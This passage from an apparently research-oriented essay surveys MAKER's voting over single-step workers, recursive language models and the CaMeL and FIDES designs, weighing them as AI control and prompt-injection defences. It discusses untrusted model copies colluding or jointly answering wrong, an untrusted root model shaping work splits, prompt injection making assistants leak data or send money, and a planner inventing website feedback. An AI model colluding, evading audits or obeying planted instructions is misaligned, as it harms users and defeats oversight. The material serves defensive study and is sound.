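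Meyerson and colleagues know that a few lines of ordinary code can solve the puzzle instantly. They chose it because every move has one known right answer and a single wrong move makes the whole run fail. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would make its first mistake after about 1,000 moves on average.

### One move per worker

Each worker received the rules, the goal, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that did not involve it. The worker returned one move and the resulting position. A program passed the accepted position, but none of the worker's reasoning, to the next worker.

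This context was short but revealed almost everything about the task. The instructions named the puzzle, and the position, the previous move and the strategy are enough to work out every remaining move. MAKER instead limited each worker's influence, since a worker could propose only one move and other workers had to agree with it.

The program put the same question to several workers and accepted an answer once it had *k* more votes than any other, with *k* set to 3 in the full run. Three matching answers settled a move at once, but if the third worker disagreed with the first two, the leading answer needed two more votes to win by four to one. The program therefore made extra calls only where workers disagreed, and the first three votes accounted for nearly all of the cost.

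Before the vote, the program discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) or in the wrong format, such as a position with a disk missing or listed twice, and asked again. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that when a worker's answer is rambling or misformatted, its reasoning has usually already gone wrong. One worker missed that the smallest disk was on top of disk 2, so it found three legal moves where the strategy should have left only one. It kept questioning the setup ("Wait, maybe the stacks are not as we think") until it ran out of space. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones.

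### The chance of a run without errors

Meyerson and colleagues calculate the chance that a whole run contains no error as

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s/m)

Here *s* is the number of moves in the task, *m* is the number of moves each worker makes (1 in MAKER), *p* is the chance that a worker gets a single move right, and *k* is the lead an answer needs to win the vote.

The fraction (1 − p)/p gives the odds of a wrong answer against a right one. The formula raises these odds to the power *k* because a wrong answer has to get *k* votes ahead to win. The same calculation appears in the *gambler's ruin* problem, where two players bet one coin at a time until one of them is *k* coins up. The outer exponent is −s/m because the vote has to come out right for all s/m subtasks. The formula treats all wrong answers as a single rival, which is the worst case for the right answer, and it assumes that workers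 err independently.

With *p* = 0.999, *s* = 1,048,575 and *m* = 1, small changes in *k* make an enormous difference:

| Lead needed (k) | Wrong moves to expect in a run | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,050 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 | about 35% |
| 3 | about 0.001 | about 99.9% |

A lead of one means accepting the first answer. Raising the lead by one vote cuts the number of wrong moves about a thousandfold, so a task a thousand times longer, with about a billion moves, would need only *k* = 4 for the same 99.9%.

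In the formula, a larger *m* helps because fewer votes have to come out right, but it also raises the cost. Two workers' answers agree only if every move matches, so the program must collect more answers to find a match when each series is longer. In the researchers' model, this multiplies the cost by 1/p^(m−1). At *p* = 0.999, giving each worker 100 moves adds only about 10%, while giving each worker 10,000 moves makes the run about 22,000 times as expensive. The mathematics therefore favours short pieces but does not require single moves. Accuracy also drops as a context fills, which is another reason to keep the pieces short.

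Before the full run, the researchers tested nine models on random moves to see which would be cheapest. gpt-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model from OpenAI, got 0.22% of moves wrong. At that error rate, the formula gives a success rate of about 99% with *k* = 3, and the researchers estimated that the run would cost $3,500. The open-weight gpt-oss-20B made about 16 times as many errors and would have needed *k* = 6, but it was cheap enough that the estimate was only $1,700. For Claude Haiku 4.5, which got 18% of moves wrong, the estimate was $71,200. The researchers chose gpt-4.1-mini over gpt-oss-20B because OpenAI's service was more reliable than the one hosting the open model.

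### Mistakes that workers share

The researchers first checked whether errors were independent by having gpt-4.1-mini answer the same 10,000 random moves twice. The result was encouraging, as it got no move wrong both times. But each set would have contained only about 22 errors. Even if each error had a one-in-twenty chance of recurring, the two sets would have had no error in common about a third of the time.

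The full run had a hundred times as many moves and did reveal shared errors. If the errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on one or two moves at most. Meyerson and colleagues found many more such moves, especially when they counted overlong answers and repaired badly formatted ones instead of discarding them. Discarding these answers removed some of the shared errors, which the researchers think mattered more than the small improvement in average accuracy.

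The worst case was move 10,241, which took 18 votes. The program listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and the list for one peg began with 14 and ended with 2. Workers misread 14 as the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. In the two published wrong answers, the workers chose the same illegal move, but one added 13 at the start of the list and the other at the end, so the program counted them as separate answers.

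It was lucky that the workers did not all write the mistake in the same way. For the right answer to win by three after 18 votes, the two wrong answers must have received at least eight votes between them. If those votes had all gone to one answer, the right answer would not have been three ahead at that point. Further samples kept favouring the right answer, so it would probably have won in the end. A program that knew the rules could have rejected both wrong answers without a vote, but MAKER's program checked only that all 20 disks were present.

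Nobody seems to have repeated the 20-disk run independently. The closest test is in *LEAD*, where Pushkin and Abbé (2026) also gave each worker one move and required a lead of three votes. They found low error rates throughout on Towers of Hanoi, which fits MAKER's success. They then tried Checkers Jumping, in which a row of red checkers and a row of blue ones must swap places. OpenAI's o4-mini solved it in 76% of runs with 11 checkers of each colour, in 16% with 12 and never with 13, although the version with 13 takes only 195 moves.

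Most of those moves were easy, but o4-mini got a few of them wrong more than half the time, usually because it dropped a checker while copying out a long row of identical ones. Voting makes errors on such moves more likely. If workers are right 40% of the time and the rest agree on one wrong answer, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right answer a 23% chance of winning, and requiring a lead of ten gives it less than 2%. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves that, for voting to work in general, the right answer must be more likely than each wrong one at every step. Halving the gap in probability between the right answer and the most likely wrong one roughly quadruples the number of votes needed.

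This wasn't quite a fair test of MAKER, because Pushkin and Abbé left out its rules for discarding answers. Those rules would catch errors like a row with a missing checker, so the results might have been much better with them. Pushkin and Abbé doubt that such rules can deal with systematic errors in general, and they are probably right, since many wrong answers are properly formatted and the right length.

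Their remedy was to give workers longer stretches of the task. When single-move workers disagreed, the program asked others to work out eight moves in a row, starting from the current position or the one before it, and took a vote on their predictions for the disputed move. This raised o4-mini's success rates to 100%, 56% and 76%, but used four to five times as many tokens. For AI control, it also means giving up some of the restriction on what each worker sees.

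Different models struggled with different moves, so a mixed group of voters might help too. Results outside puzzles are less hopeful. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that a vote among three models gained about one percentage point, when it would have gained about nine if the models' errors were independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, so better models may not solve this.

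Adding voters doesn't remove errors of this kind. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) calculates how well a majority vote would do with infinitely many voters, each right 80% of the time. With the correlations typically found between open-weight models from different families, 21% to 90% of a single model's errors would remain. Errors made by copies of one model are presumably even more correlated.

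### Would single-step workers be safer?

Meyerson and colleagues argue that if large problems can be cut into tiny steps, each model's view of the world and its influence can be "strictly limited". They expect this to make models easier to audit and to sandbox (run in a closed-off environment). Running several workers independently on each step should also make collusion harder, and small models, which the researchers consider less dangerous, can do most of the work. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) makes similar claims for a general audience.

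The experiment did not test any of this. No worker had a reason to sabotage the puzzle, and nobody measured what workers could infer from their contexts or whether an auditor would notice a bad worker. The million correct moves are evidence about how reliable workers are when, as far as anyone knows, they are all trying to find the next move.

The point about small models is the most convincing. If the steps are so simple that a weak, well-understood model can do them, a company can leave out the untrusted model altogether, though someone would still need to work out what the steps are.

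Auditing is easier in one respect, because a single move is either right or wrong. But the run needed more than three million answers, or about 1.7 billion tokens, so checking them all would take a program. If a program can check every step, voting adds little. People who checked one step in a hundred by hand would miss a single bad step 99% of the time, and one bad step is enough to make the solution to this puzzle fail.

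Separate contexts stop workers from colluding by exchanging messages, and a list of 20 disks leaves little room to hide one. But copies of a model can give the same answer without communicating, as when several misread the same peg. Copies that shared a motive could also arrive at the same wrong answer separately, and the vote count would show only agreement. *DIANOIA* (2026) reaches the same conclusion mathematically, finding that the gain from voting disappears in the worst case, where errors are correlated adversarially.

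Even rare failures shared by all the workers could ruin a million-step run. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) represents shared failure as a hidden state that occasionally changes every worker's error rate at once. If this happened on one step in 100,000, and the wrong answer always won when it did, a million-step run would contain about ten wrong moves. Its chance of having none would be about one in 36,000, however large *k* was. Deliberate errors could be worse, since they would not have to fall at random.

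A limited view could still help if it kept workers from knowing when a wrong answer would serve their aims. Workers who can't tell a real payment from a practice exercise, for example, have less basis for agreeing on when to answer wrongly. The safety case therefore depends on hiding the purpose of the work. MAKER's instructions stated that purpose openly, and the experiment didn't need to hide it.

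### Where the steps came from

Towers of Hanoi is unusually easy to split. People wrote the strategy, so no worker had to think of one. The current position also sums up the earlier moves, so the worker making move 500,000 needs nothing from the first 499,998. Ought's volunteers had a similar advantage with the attendance puzzle, once somebody had found the six cases to track. The moves in Towers of Hanoi are also all of the same kind, which let the researchers estimate error rates in advance and compare answers by exact match.

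Few tasks are as orderly as this puzzle, and the damage one worker does may not show up in the next one's instructions. *OS-Marathon* (2026) describes a computer-use test in which one worker deleted receipts that had already been processed, and the next misunderstood the state it inherited.

Meyerson and colleagues made an early attempt to have models do the splitting as well. The task was multiplying large numbers, which is hard for language models without tools. Some workers proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and combine the results, and others voted on the proposals. The program repeated this on the smaller problems to a fixed depth, and workers solved the smallest ones directly. Other workers then combined the answers, again with a vote. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers.

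This is an easy test, because multiplication has a textbook method for splitting it up, which the model had surely seen in training. The test also dropped the division of roles that AI control relies on. The same model, gpt-4.1-mini, proposed the splits, voted on them, solved the pieces and combined the answers, and the workers at the top of the tree saw the whole problem. The researchers consider it an open question whether some important problems can't be split this finely, or would take too much computation to split.

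## Models that split their own work

A *recursive language model* splits the work itself, unlike MAKER's workers. It can call itself or another model to solve a subproblem. Each call opens a fresh context containing only what the caller puts there, and returns only the answer. The called model can also make its own calls.

Researchers developed these systems mainly because models can read only so much at once. The systems isolate each call to save space, not to keep information secret. The result looks a lot like the tree of workers in the control proposal, except that no trusted process is at the top.

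### A call inside a call

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example in which a model has to work out add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. The model can do this by making a call for each inner expression:

| Step | Active context | Suspended contexts | What the active instance does |
|---|---|---|---|
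| 1 | add(square(double(2)), 1) | None | Calls for the value of square(double(2)) |
| 2 | square(double(2)) | The one from step 1 | Calls for the value of double(2) |
| 3 | double(2) | Those from steps 1 and 2 | Returns 4 |
| 4 | The one from step 2, plus the answer 4 | The one from step 1 | Squares 4 to get 16 and returns 6 |
| 5 | The one from step 1, plus the answer 6 | None | Adds 1 and gives the final answer, 7 |

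While one instance works, the instances above it wait. The instance that doubles 2 can't see that another will square the result, and the top instance never sees the 4. But instances closer to the top see more of the task. The top one sees the whole expression, and the one below it sees most of it.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) measures the size of such a run in two ways. *Global space* is the total length of all the open contexts, including the suspended ones. *Local space* is the length of the longest one. If the three contexts in step 3 contained 400, 250 and 100 tokens, the global space would be 750 tokens and the local space 400. Only the local space has to fit in the model's context window, because software can store the suspended contexts elsewhere.

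### Keeping a long input outside the model

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, December 2025) applied the idea to inputs too long for any model to read at once. The software stores the user's prompt as a variable in a Python environment. At first, it gives the *root* model, which is in charge of the job, little more than the prompt's length and instructions for accessing it. The root model then writes code to look at parts of the prompt, for example by printing the first 10,000 characters or searching for a word, and the software shows it a shortened version of the output.

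The code can also call models. In a few lines, the root can cut a million characters into ten parts, ask a model the same question about each part, save the ten answers and have another model combine them. A loop in this code can make thousands of calls, whereas most agents that delegate work have to write out each task word for word and so can delegate only a few.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 as the root and the cheaper GPT-5-mini answering the calls. They used four benchmarks:

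- CodeQA asks multiple-choice questions about collections of program code, up to 4.2 million tokens long.
- BrowseComp-Plus asks research questions that require facts from several of 1,000 documents, which together run to between 6 and 11 million tokens.
- OOLONG requires classifying nearly every entry in a list of 131,000 tokens and then adding up the results.
- OOLONG-Pairs, which the researchers created, asks for all *pairs* of entries that meet some condition. Its lists are only 32,000 tokens long, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the length.

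The comparisons included GPT-5 on its own and an agent that summarises its context whenever it fills up. They also included CodeAct, which can run code and call models but has the whole prompt in its context. The researchers also tested two coding agents, OpenCode with GPT-5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.1. Both did much better with the input in a file than in the prompt. The table gives scores in percent, with the average cost per task where the researchers report it.

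| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Summarising agent | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| CodeAct with calls | 24.0 ($0.06) | 0.0 | 40.0 ($0.85) | 28.4 ($1.11) |
| OpenCode, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Claude Code, input in a file | 62.0 ($1.25) | 84.0 ($2.03) | 48.0 ($0.98) | 6.5 ($2.99) |
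| Zhang's system, no calls | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| Zhang's system, one level of calls | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

On the first two benchmarks, nearly all of the gain came from keeping the input outside the model. Zhang's system scored 88% on BrowseComp-Plus without any calls, and OpenCode scored higher with just a file. Calls mattered more on the other two, where the answer depends on almost every entry. Without calls, the model often used keyword rules to classify the entries. Calls were also less useful to a weaker root model. With the open-weight Qwen3-Coder, adding calls raised the OOLONG-Pairs score from 17.3% to 23.1% but lowered the CodeQA score from 66% to 56%, and allowing nested calls had mixed results.

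Costs varied widely between runs. The median run cost less than asking GPT-5 directly, but a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer raised the average. Qwen3-Coder made thousands of calls on simple tasks until the researchers added a warning to its instructions.

How the root splits the work matters a lot. On LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems with linked subproblems, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% on its own and 50.6% as a recursive model. But on the mathematics problems, the recursive version scored only 5.6%, compared with 26% for GPT-5.2 alone. The researchers then told the root to have a model list the subproblems, send each one out in a self-contained prompt, and check every answer before using it. This raised the overall score to 65.6%. Similar advice lowered GPT-5.2's score in a single context to 28.6%, so a plan for splitting the work seems to have helped little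 without separate contexts for carrying it out.

### What short contexts can compute

Yang, Srebro and Li asked how much a recursive model could do in principle if each of its contexts had to stay short. Let *n* be the length of the input and S(n) the length allowed for a context, up to a constant factor. Their main theorem holds whenever S(n) is at least *n*:

TIME(2^O(S(n))) ⊆ RM(O(S(n)), ∞, ∞)

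The left side is the set of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in S(n). The right side is the set of problems that recursive models can solve given limits on the length of the active context, the depth of the calls and the total number of tokens. The infinity signs mean the last two are unlimited. So a recursive model with an active context of order S(n) can solve any problem that takes time exponential in S(n).

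A model that writes all its reasoning in one context of that length can solve only problems that take up to about S(n)² steps. Ignoring constant factors, if S(n) is 50, that is 2,500 steps, while 2^50 is more than a quadrillion. Models that summarise as they go and recursive models with a fixed number of levels fall in between. Yang and colleagues also prove that more elaborate software for organising the calls can't improve on the theorem by more than constant factors in the context length.

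The proof simulates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes one cell of a long tape at a time. The tape may be too long for any context, so the recursive model asks questions about it instead of storing it. Suppose it needs the contents of cell 7 after step 1,000. It first asks where the machine was just before that step. If the machine was somewhere else, cell 7 did not change, and the model asks what the cell contained after step 999. If the machine was at cell 7, the model asks what state the machine was in and what it was reading, then looks up what it would have written. Every question leads to questions about an earlier step, until the model reaches step 0, when the tape contains only the input.

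Each context therefore needs the input and a few short numbers, such as the step and the cell. Even a step number in the billions takes only about 30 bits.

Each context stays short, but the whole run may be long. Calls may have to nest as deep as the number of steps, which can be exponential in S(n). The basic recursive model also repeats calls because it doesn't store past answers, though adding a store would avoid this. In the proof's estimate, the number of calls can grow fourfold with each step of the simulated machine, so 20 steps could take about a trillion calls. The theorem also shows only that a suitable model exists, and training might not produce it. It doesn't settle the debate about Ought's work either, which was about the overhead of splitting hard problems.

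### Why a short context can still give everything away

The theorem is of limited use for AI control because it doesn't cover contexts shorter than the input, which control usually needs. Its contexts are short compared with the working, but since S(n) is at least *n*, each has room for the whole input, and in the proof each contains it. If the input were a company's accounts, the instance that looks up cell 7 would have a complete copy of them.

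In a second proof in the same paper, each context contains a snapshot of a different kind of theoretical machine, including everything on its tape, rather than a copy of the input. The instance must work out whether the machine will eventually accept. The snapshot may no longer include the original input, but the proof does nothing to remove it. The instance can work out everything that follows from the snapshot, as MAKER's workers could from the position of the disks. Other ways of splitting a problem may reveal much less, but neither proof was designed to find them.

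The paper's experiments show that this depends on the task. One of them used SAT, the problem of deciding whether any set of yes-or-no choices satisfies a list of conditions. In a published example, five scientists decide whether to join a project, and one condition is that Alice and Carol can't both join. The model tries choices one at a time and makes a call for each. One instance gets the task "Alice=True, Carol=True", finds that this breaks the condition, and returns "No". Its task is very short, but its context also contains the original puzzle, with all the names and conditions, because it needs the conditions to check a choice.

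Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters to do this kind of search. On 100 puzzles at each difficulty level, it solved 98% of the easy ones, 95% of the medium ones and 64% of the hard ones, although its training included no hard puzzles. The much larger Qwen3-235B scored 88%, 65% and 51%. Guessing would score 50%. Qwen3-235B had no special training for these puzzles, so some of the difference probably comes from the training rather than the recursion.

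The second experiment, on 4×4 Go, was a fairer test. The researchers trained the same tiny model in three ways to reproduce a solver's search for a forced win. One version kept all its work in a single context, another erased finished work but kept the results, and the recursive version opened a new context for each position.

| Version | Whole search correct | Whole search correct, searches longer than in training | Longest context (tokens) |
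|---|---|---|---|
| Single context | 73.4% | 1.0% | 16,356 |
| Single context with erasing | 71.0% | 5.6% | 595 |
| Recursive | 91.8% | 38.5% | 54 |

In the first two columns, the model predicted each token given the correct earlier steps, so its mistakes could not build up. When the models ran the search themselves, all three versions named the right winner more than 96% of the time. Many of those right answers came from invalid searches, particularly in the single-context version, so a right answer on such a small board is weak evidence of how the model reached it.

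The contexts in Go revealed less than those in SAT. An instance received one position and no information about where the search had started. This was possible because a position in Go, like one in Towers of Hanoi, contains everything a player needs to continue.

### Learning from a narrow view

Isolation may also affect what a model learns. In the September 2026 paper that provided the arithmetic example, Yang and colleagues trained two models of the same design on the same expressions. One learned from the complete written record of all the calls, and the other saw only the active context at each step. The model with the complete record needed more examples but eventually did just as well on new expressions of the same kind.

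On runs 25% to 50% over the training limit, the isolated model got 99.3% right and the other model got 24.5%. On runs more than five times the limit, the scores were 76.4% and 9.7%. The isolated model lost accuracy on these longest runs because some of its own contexts were also longer than any it had trained on.

The researchers attribute this to models learning shortcuts. They created training examples in which the result of a deeply nested call always equaled the final answer. Both models scored 100% as long as this held. When it didn't, the model with the complete record scored 7% and gave the nested call's result 92.7% of the time, while the isolated model, which couldn't see that result, scored 87.3%.

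They also give a mathematical argument, which assumes that a learner picks the shortest rule that fits its training data. Suppose the shortest fitting rule that uses the complete record is shorter than any fitting rule that uses only the active context. Then that rule must sometimes change its answer to a familiar subproblem when the surrounding text changes. Otherwise, the learner could apply the same rule to the active context alone and get an equally short rule, which contradicts the assumption.

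This fits what Radhakrishnan and colleagues found when they kept a user's wrong suggestion away from the instances answering subquestions. It may also help with control. Apart from random variation, a worker has to respond to the same context in the same way, whichever job it comes from. A company that tests a worker on the exact contexts it will receive in real use can therefore expect similar behaviour there, but not on subproblems that the tests didn't include.

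The result also relies on the right answer depending only on the active context, which wasn't true for the totals worker in the invoice example. Arithmetic expressions with a known correct split are close to the best case for isolation, and large models already trained on ordinary text may behave differently.

### Who decides what each call sees

Recursive systems leave a record that people can inspect. Every call has a written question and answer, and the software can save the reasoning behind the answer even though the caller never sees it. In Zhang's system, a reviewer can also read the code that sends each part of the input to a call, and ten lines of code may make a thousand calls. Checking a thousand answers is harder and would probably require another program.

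But the root model writes that code. It can access the entire input, even if it reads only a little at a time, and it chooses what to pass on. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 instructions with examples in which each call contains the user's full question and some of the documents, and told it not to worry about putting "a lot of context" into a call. The advice for LongCoT-mini is much closer to context isolation, since it says that the models answering subproblems never see the overall problem. But the first call still sends the full text to a model to draw up the plan.

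If the root is untrusted, the split is untrusted too, because the root has access to the task's purpose, decides which questions to ask and can disregard the answers. Narrow contexts further down restrict only the models that answer the calls. Zhang and colleagues also gave the root's job to the stronger model and the pieces to the weaker one, which saves money but reverses the assignment in the control proposal.

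A small trusted model might learn to do the splitting. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on about 1,000 recordings of the much larger Qwen3-Coder acting as the root. They did not train it to answer calls, since a call is just an ordinary question to a model. Qwen3-8B's scores as a recursive model improved by a median of 28% across the four benchmarks. This is encouraging, but a trusted model that learns from an untrusted one may copy bad behavior as well as skill, so someone would need to check the recordings before training.

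A company could also leave the untrusted model in charge and have a fixed program inspect its calls to other models, refusing any that contain too much text or certain kinds of data. This filter would limit what the called models learn, but the model in charge, called the root, would still have access to everything. Restricting the root means removing some of that access, for instance by having it plan the work without reading the documents. Zhang and colleagues say the best way to build guardrails for these systems remains largely unexplored.

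## A planner that never reads untrusted text

A model can plan a job without reading the documents involved. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a system called CaMeL that works this way. CaMeL is designed for a trusted planning model and untrusted documents, whereas in AI control the model itself is untrusted. Even so, like factored cognition for AI control, it limits what each model sees and puts ordinary software between the models.

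In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI assistant will read while working for a user. If the assistant follows them as if they came from the user, it may leak private data or send money to a stranger.

The problem is hard because a model receives its user's request and the documents as one stream of text, and nobody knows a reliable way to make it obey instructions in one part and ignore them in the other. Developers can train another model to spot suspicious text, but Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", considers a 99% detection rate too low for security because attackers will look for the 1% of attacks that get through (*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, 2025).

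### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) earlier proposed dividing the assistant into two models. The *privileged model* takes the user's request and can use tools, such as sending an email. The *quarantined model* reads untrusted text and has no tools. Willison wrote that developers should expect this model to go rogue at any moment. An ordinary program, the controller, carries data between the two.

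Suppose the user wants a summary of their latest email. The privileged model sends the controller an instruction to fetch the email, and the controller stores it as VAR1. The privileged model then sends an instruction to summarize VAR1. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2. When the privileged model sends an instruction to display VAR2, the controller shows the summary to the user. The privileged model receives only the two labels, not the email or the summary. Willison allowed one exception, which is that the privileged model may see the quarantined model's answer if the controller can check it against a fixed list, such as a set of categories.

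He also called his solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. Debenedetti and colleagues found that, although the quarantined model can't send an email, a document could mislead it into giving the privileged model the wrong address to send one to.

### Sending Bob his document

Willison explains CaMeL with an example from the CaMeL paper. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document Bob requested at their last meeting, and says that the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. The privileged model, or *planner*, reads this request but not the notes. It writes a program in a restricted version of Python, a language that models write well, and CaMeL's interpreter runs the program.

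| Step | Who or what does it | Input | Where the result comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the meeting notes | A search tool | The planner's search terms | The notes |
| Extract the document's name | The quarantined model | The notes | The notes |
| Extract Bob's address | The quarantined model | The notes | The notes |
| Fetch the document | A storage tool | The extracted name | The document and the notes |
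| Send the email | An email tool, if the policy allows it | The document and the address | |

The interpreter tags each value with the information in the last column and with who may read it. A value made from several others depends on all of them. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) shows how such tags combine in FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text that draws on both. If the same two lists instead named the people who could have tampered with each file, the list for the combined text would include all four.

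Before the last step, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. The policy might always allow the assistant to fetch notes but let it send email only to trusted recipients. Bob's address came from the notes, so the interpreter can't assume that the user chose it. If the address is on the user's list of trusted contacts, the interpreter sends the email. Otherwise, it asks the user. Another rule could check whether Bob is allowed to read the document.

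These checks don't verify that the quarantined model extracted the right name. If text in the notes causes it to name another document that Bob may also read, the email will pass both rules. Untrusted text can therefore still make an allowed action go wrong, even though CaMeL limits which actions it can cause.

Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says even he has trouble thinking through such rules. If the rules are too strict, the assistant will keep asking for permission, and users will get into the habit of saying yes.

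### What protection costs

AgentDojo is a set of 97 ordinary assistant tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. Researchers run the tasks as they are, then again with hostile instructions planted in the data. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compare results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

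| | No defence | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, no attack | 83.0% | 53.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 57.7% | 0% |
| Input tokens per task, median (mean) | 2,004 (3,764) | 3,643 (13,463) |
| Output tokens per task, median (mean) | 271 (303) | 585 (1,843) |

Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran the undefended assistant themselves but copied CaMeL's success rates from published results, so small differences between the two mean little. CaMeL stopped every attack, but it reduced usefulness by about 29 percentage points when there was no attack. Under attack, it completed slightly more tasks than the undefended assistant.

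The token figures are less clear. The paper's text puts CaMeL's token use for the median task at 2.82 times the input and 2.73 times the output, but the medians above work out at 1.8 and 2.2 times. The means are 3.6 and 6.1 times those without a defence, which suggests that a minority of tasks use far more tokens than the rest. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes CaMeL's longer running time to writing whole programs, rewriting them after errors and making extra calls to the quarantined model.

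Developers of competing defences report worse results for CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) found that CaMeL's released code stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, and *AgentSys* (2026) also reports a completion rate of about 30%. In tests on small models, *CapLite* (2026) found that 20 of 13,935 attacks got past CaMeL, and that CaMeL used 93,700 tokens per run, compared with 28,000 for an undefended assistant. Competitors have little reason to get the best out of CaMeL, but they agree that it blocks practically all attacks and that it either completes few tasks or uses many more tokens.

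Blocking every attack in AgentDojo is not very strong evidence by itself that a defense works. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used a model to rewrite everything the assistant's tools returned, removing anything suspicious. This also reduced successful attacks to 0%, and the assistant completed 74.1% of ordinary tasks. But some attacks they designed against this filter got through, and they conclude that the benchmark's attacks are too weak. The better reason to trust CaMeL is that its planner never reads the planted text, however clever it is.

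### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

CaMeL's planner has to write its program before it knows what the documents say. Costa and colleagues describe a task as *data independent* if a single sequence of actions completes it whatever the data turn out to be. In a slightly simplified notation, this means

⋂_{d ∈ D} T(d) ≠ ∅

where *D* is the set of all data the assistant might find, and T(d) is the set of action sequences that complete the task if it finds *d*. Summarizing three emails and sending the summary to a colleague is data independent, because the assistant reads, summarizes and sends regardless of what the emails say. Doing whatever is due today on a to-do list is data dependent, because the items on the list determine the actions.

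A program can handle some data-dependent tasks by branching. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting that their emails propose, the planner can write one branch for finding a proposal and another for finding none. But it can't write a branch for everything that might be on a to-do list. Costa and colleagues classify 5% of the workspace tasks, 10% of the travel tasks, 43.8% of the banking tasks and 42.9% of the Slack tasks as data dependent, which makes 20 of the 97 tasks. CaMeL lost the equivalent of about 28 tasks in the comparison above, so some of the loss probably has other causes. One is that the planner must write code to process a tool's output without seeing an example, and AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't specify the format.

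A planner that can't read untrusted text may also make things up. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the assistant to look at the websites of two people, Dora and Eve, and send them feedback. In a published run with a later version of CaMeL, the planner wrote the feedback into its program before any tool had fetched the pages. It complimented Dora on her site's "clean design" and informative content, but apart from the planted text, her page said only that it was her personal website and gave her email address. The researchers present this as a completed task, so AgentDojo scores may understate what is lost when the planner can't read untrusted text.

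The system uses more tokens when the plan must cover more situations. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts it to assistants that operate a desktop computer, where the plan has to cover the many ways of navigating the desktop. On 17 tasks, the protected assistant produced 456,105 tokens of output, compared with 13,120 without the protection. It had up to five attempts at each task, which probably explains part of the increase.

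FIDES fixes less of the plan in advance. Its planner chooses one step at a time and can read results from trusted sources, while the software replaces untrusted results with labels. When the next step depends on an untrusted document, the planner can ask a quarantined model a question that allows only a yes or no, or a choice from a short list. A yes or no gives the document one bit of influence over the plan, which is too little to carry an instruction. With FIDES's policies switched on, no attack in AgentDojo succeeded, after Costa and colleagues excluded some that the benchmark had scored incorrectly. Using GPT-4o, FIDES completed 41% to 59% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the setting. Costa and colleagues left the restricted answers out of these tests because most tasks didn't need them.

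Better planners reduce the loss. When Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, the share of travel tasks completed rose from 41% to 68%. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a planner that takes the policy into account when choosing its steps. With another reasoning model, o3-mini, it completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without asking a person for help, while FIDES completed 50.1%.

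### Several agents, each with its own planner

Many assistants now consist of several agents, with a coordinator that passes jobs to specialists. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that giving each agent its own copy of CaMeL doesn't fully protect the group. Each specialist treats the coordinator as its user, so if the coordinator pastes website text into a message, the specialist's planner reads that text as part of a trusted request. The researchers prove, under mild assumptions, that any such group can have this problem if at least one of its tools returns untrusted text. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2026) make the more general point in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system.

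To prevent this, Peters-Gill and colleagues developed an extension, multi-CaMeL, which splits each message between agents into two parts. The first part contains the instruction, which the specialist's planner reads. The interpreter rejects the instruction if any of it depends on a tool's output. The second part carries data from tools, with its tags, under labels that the planner can use without seeing the data.

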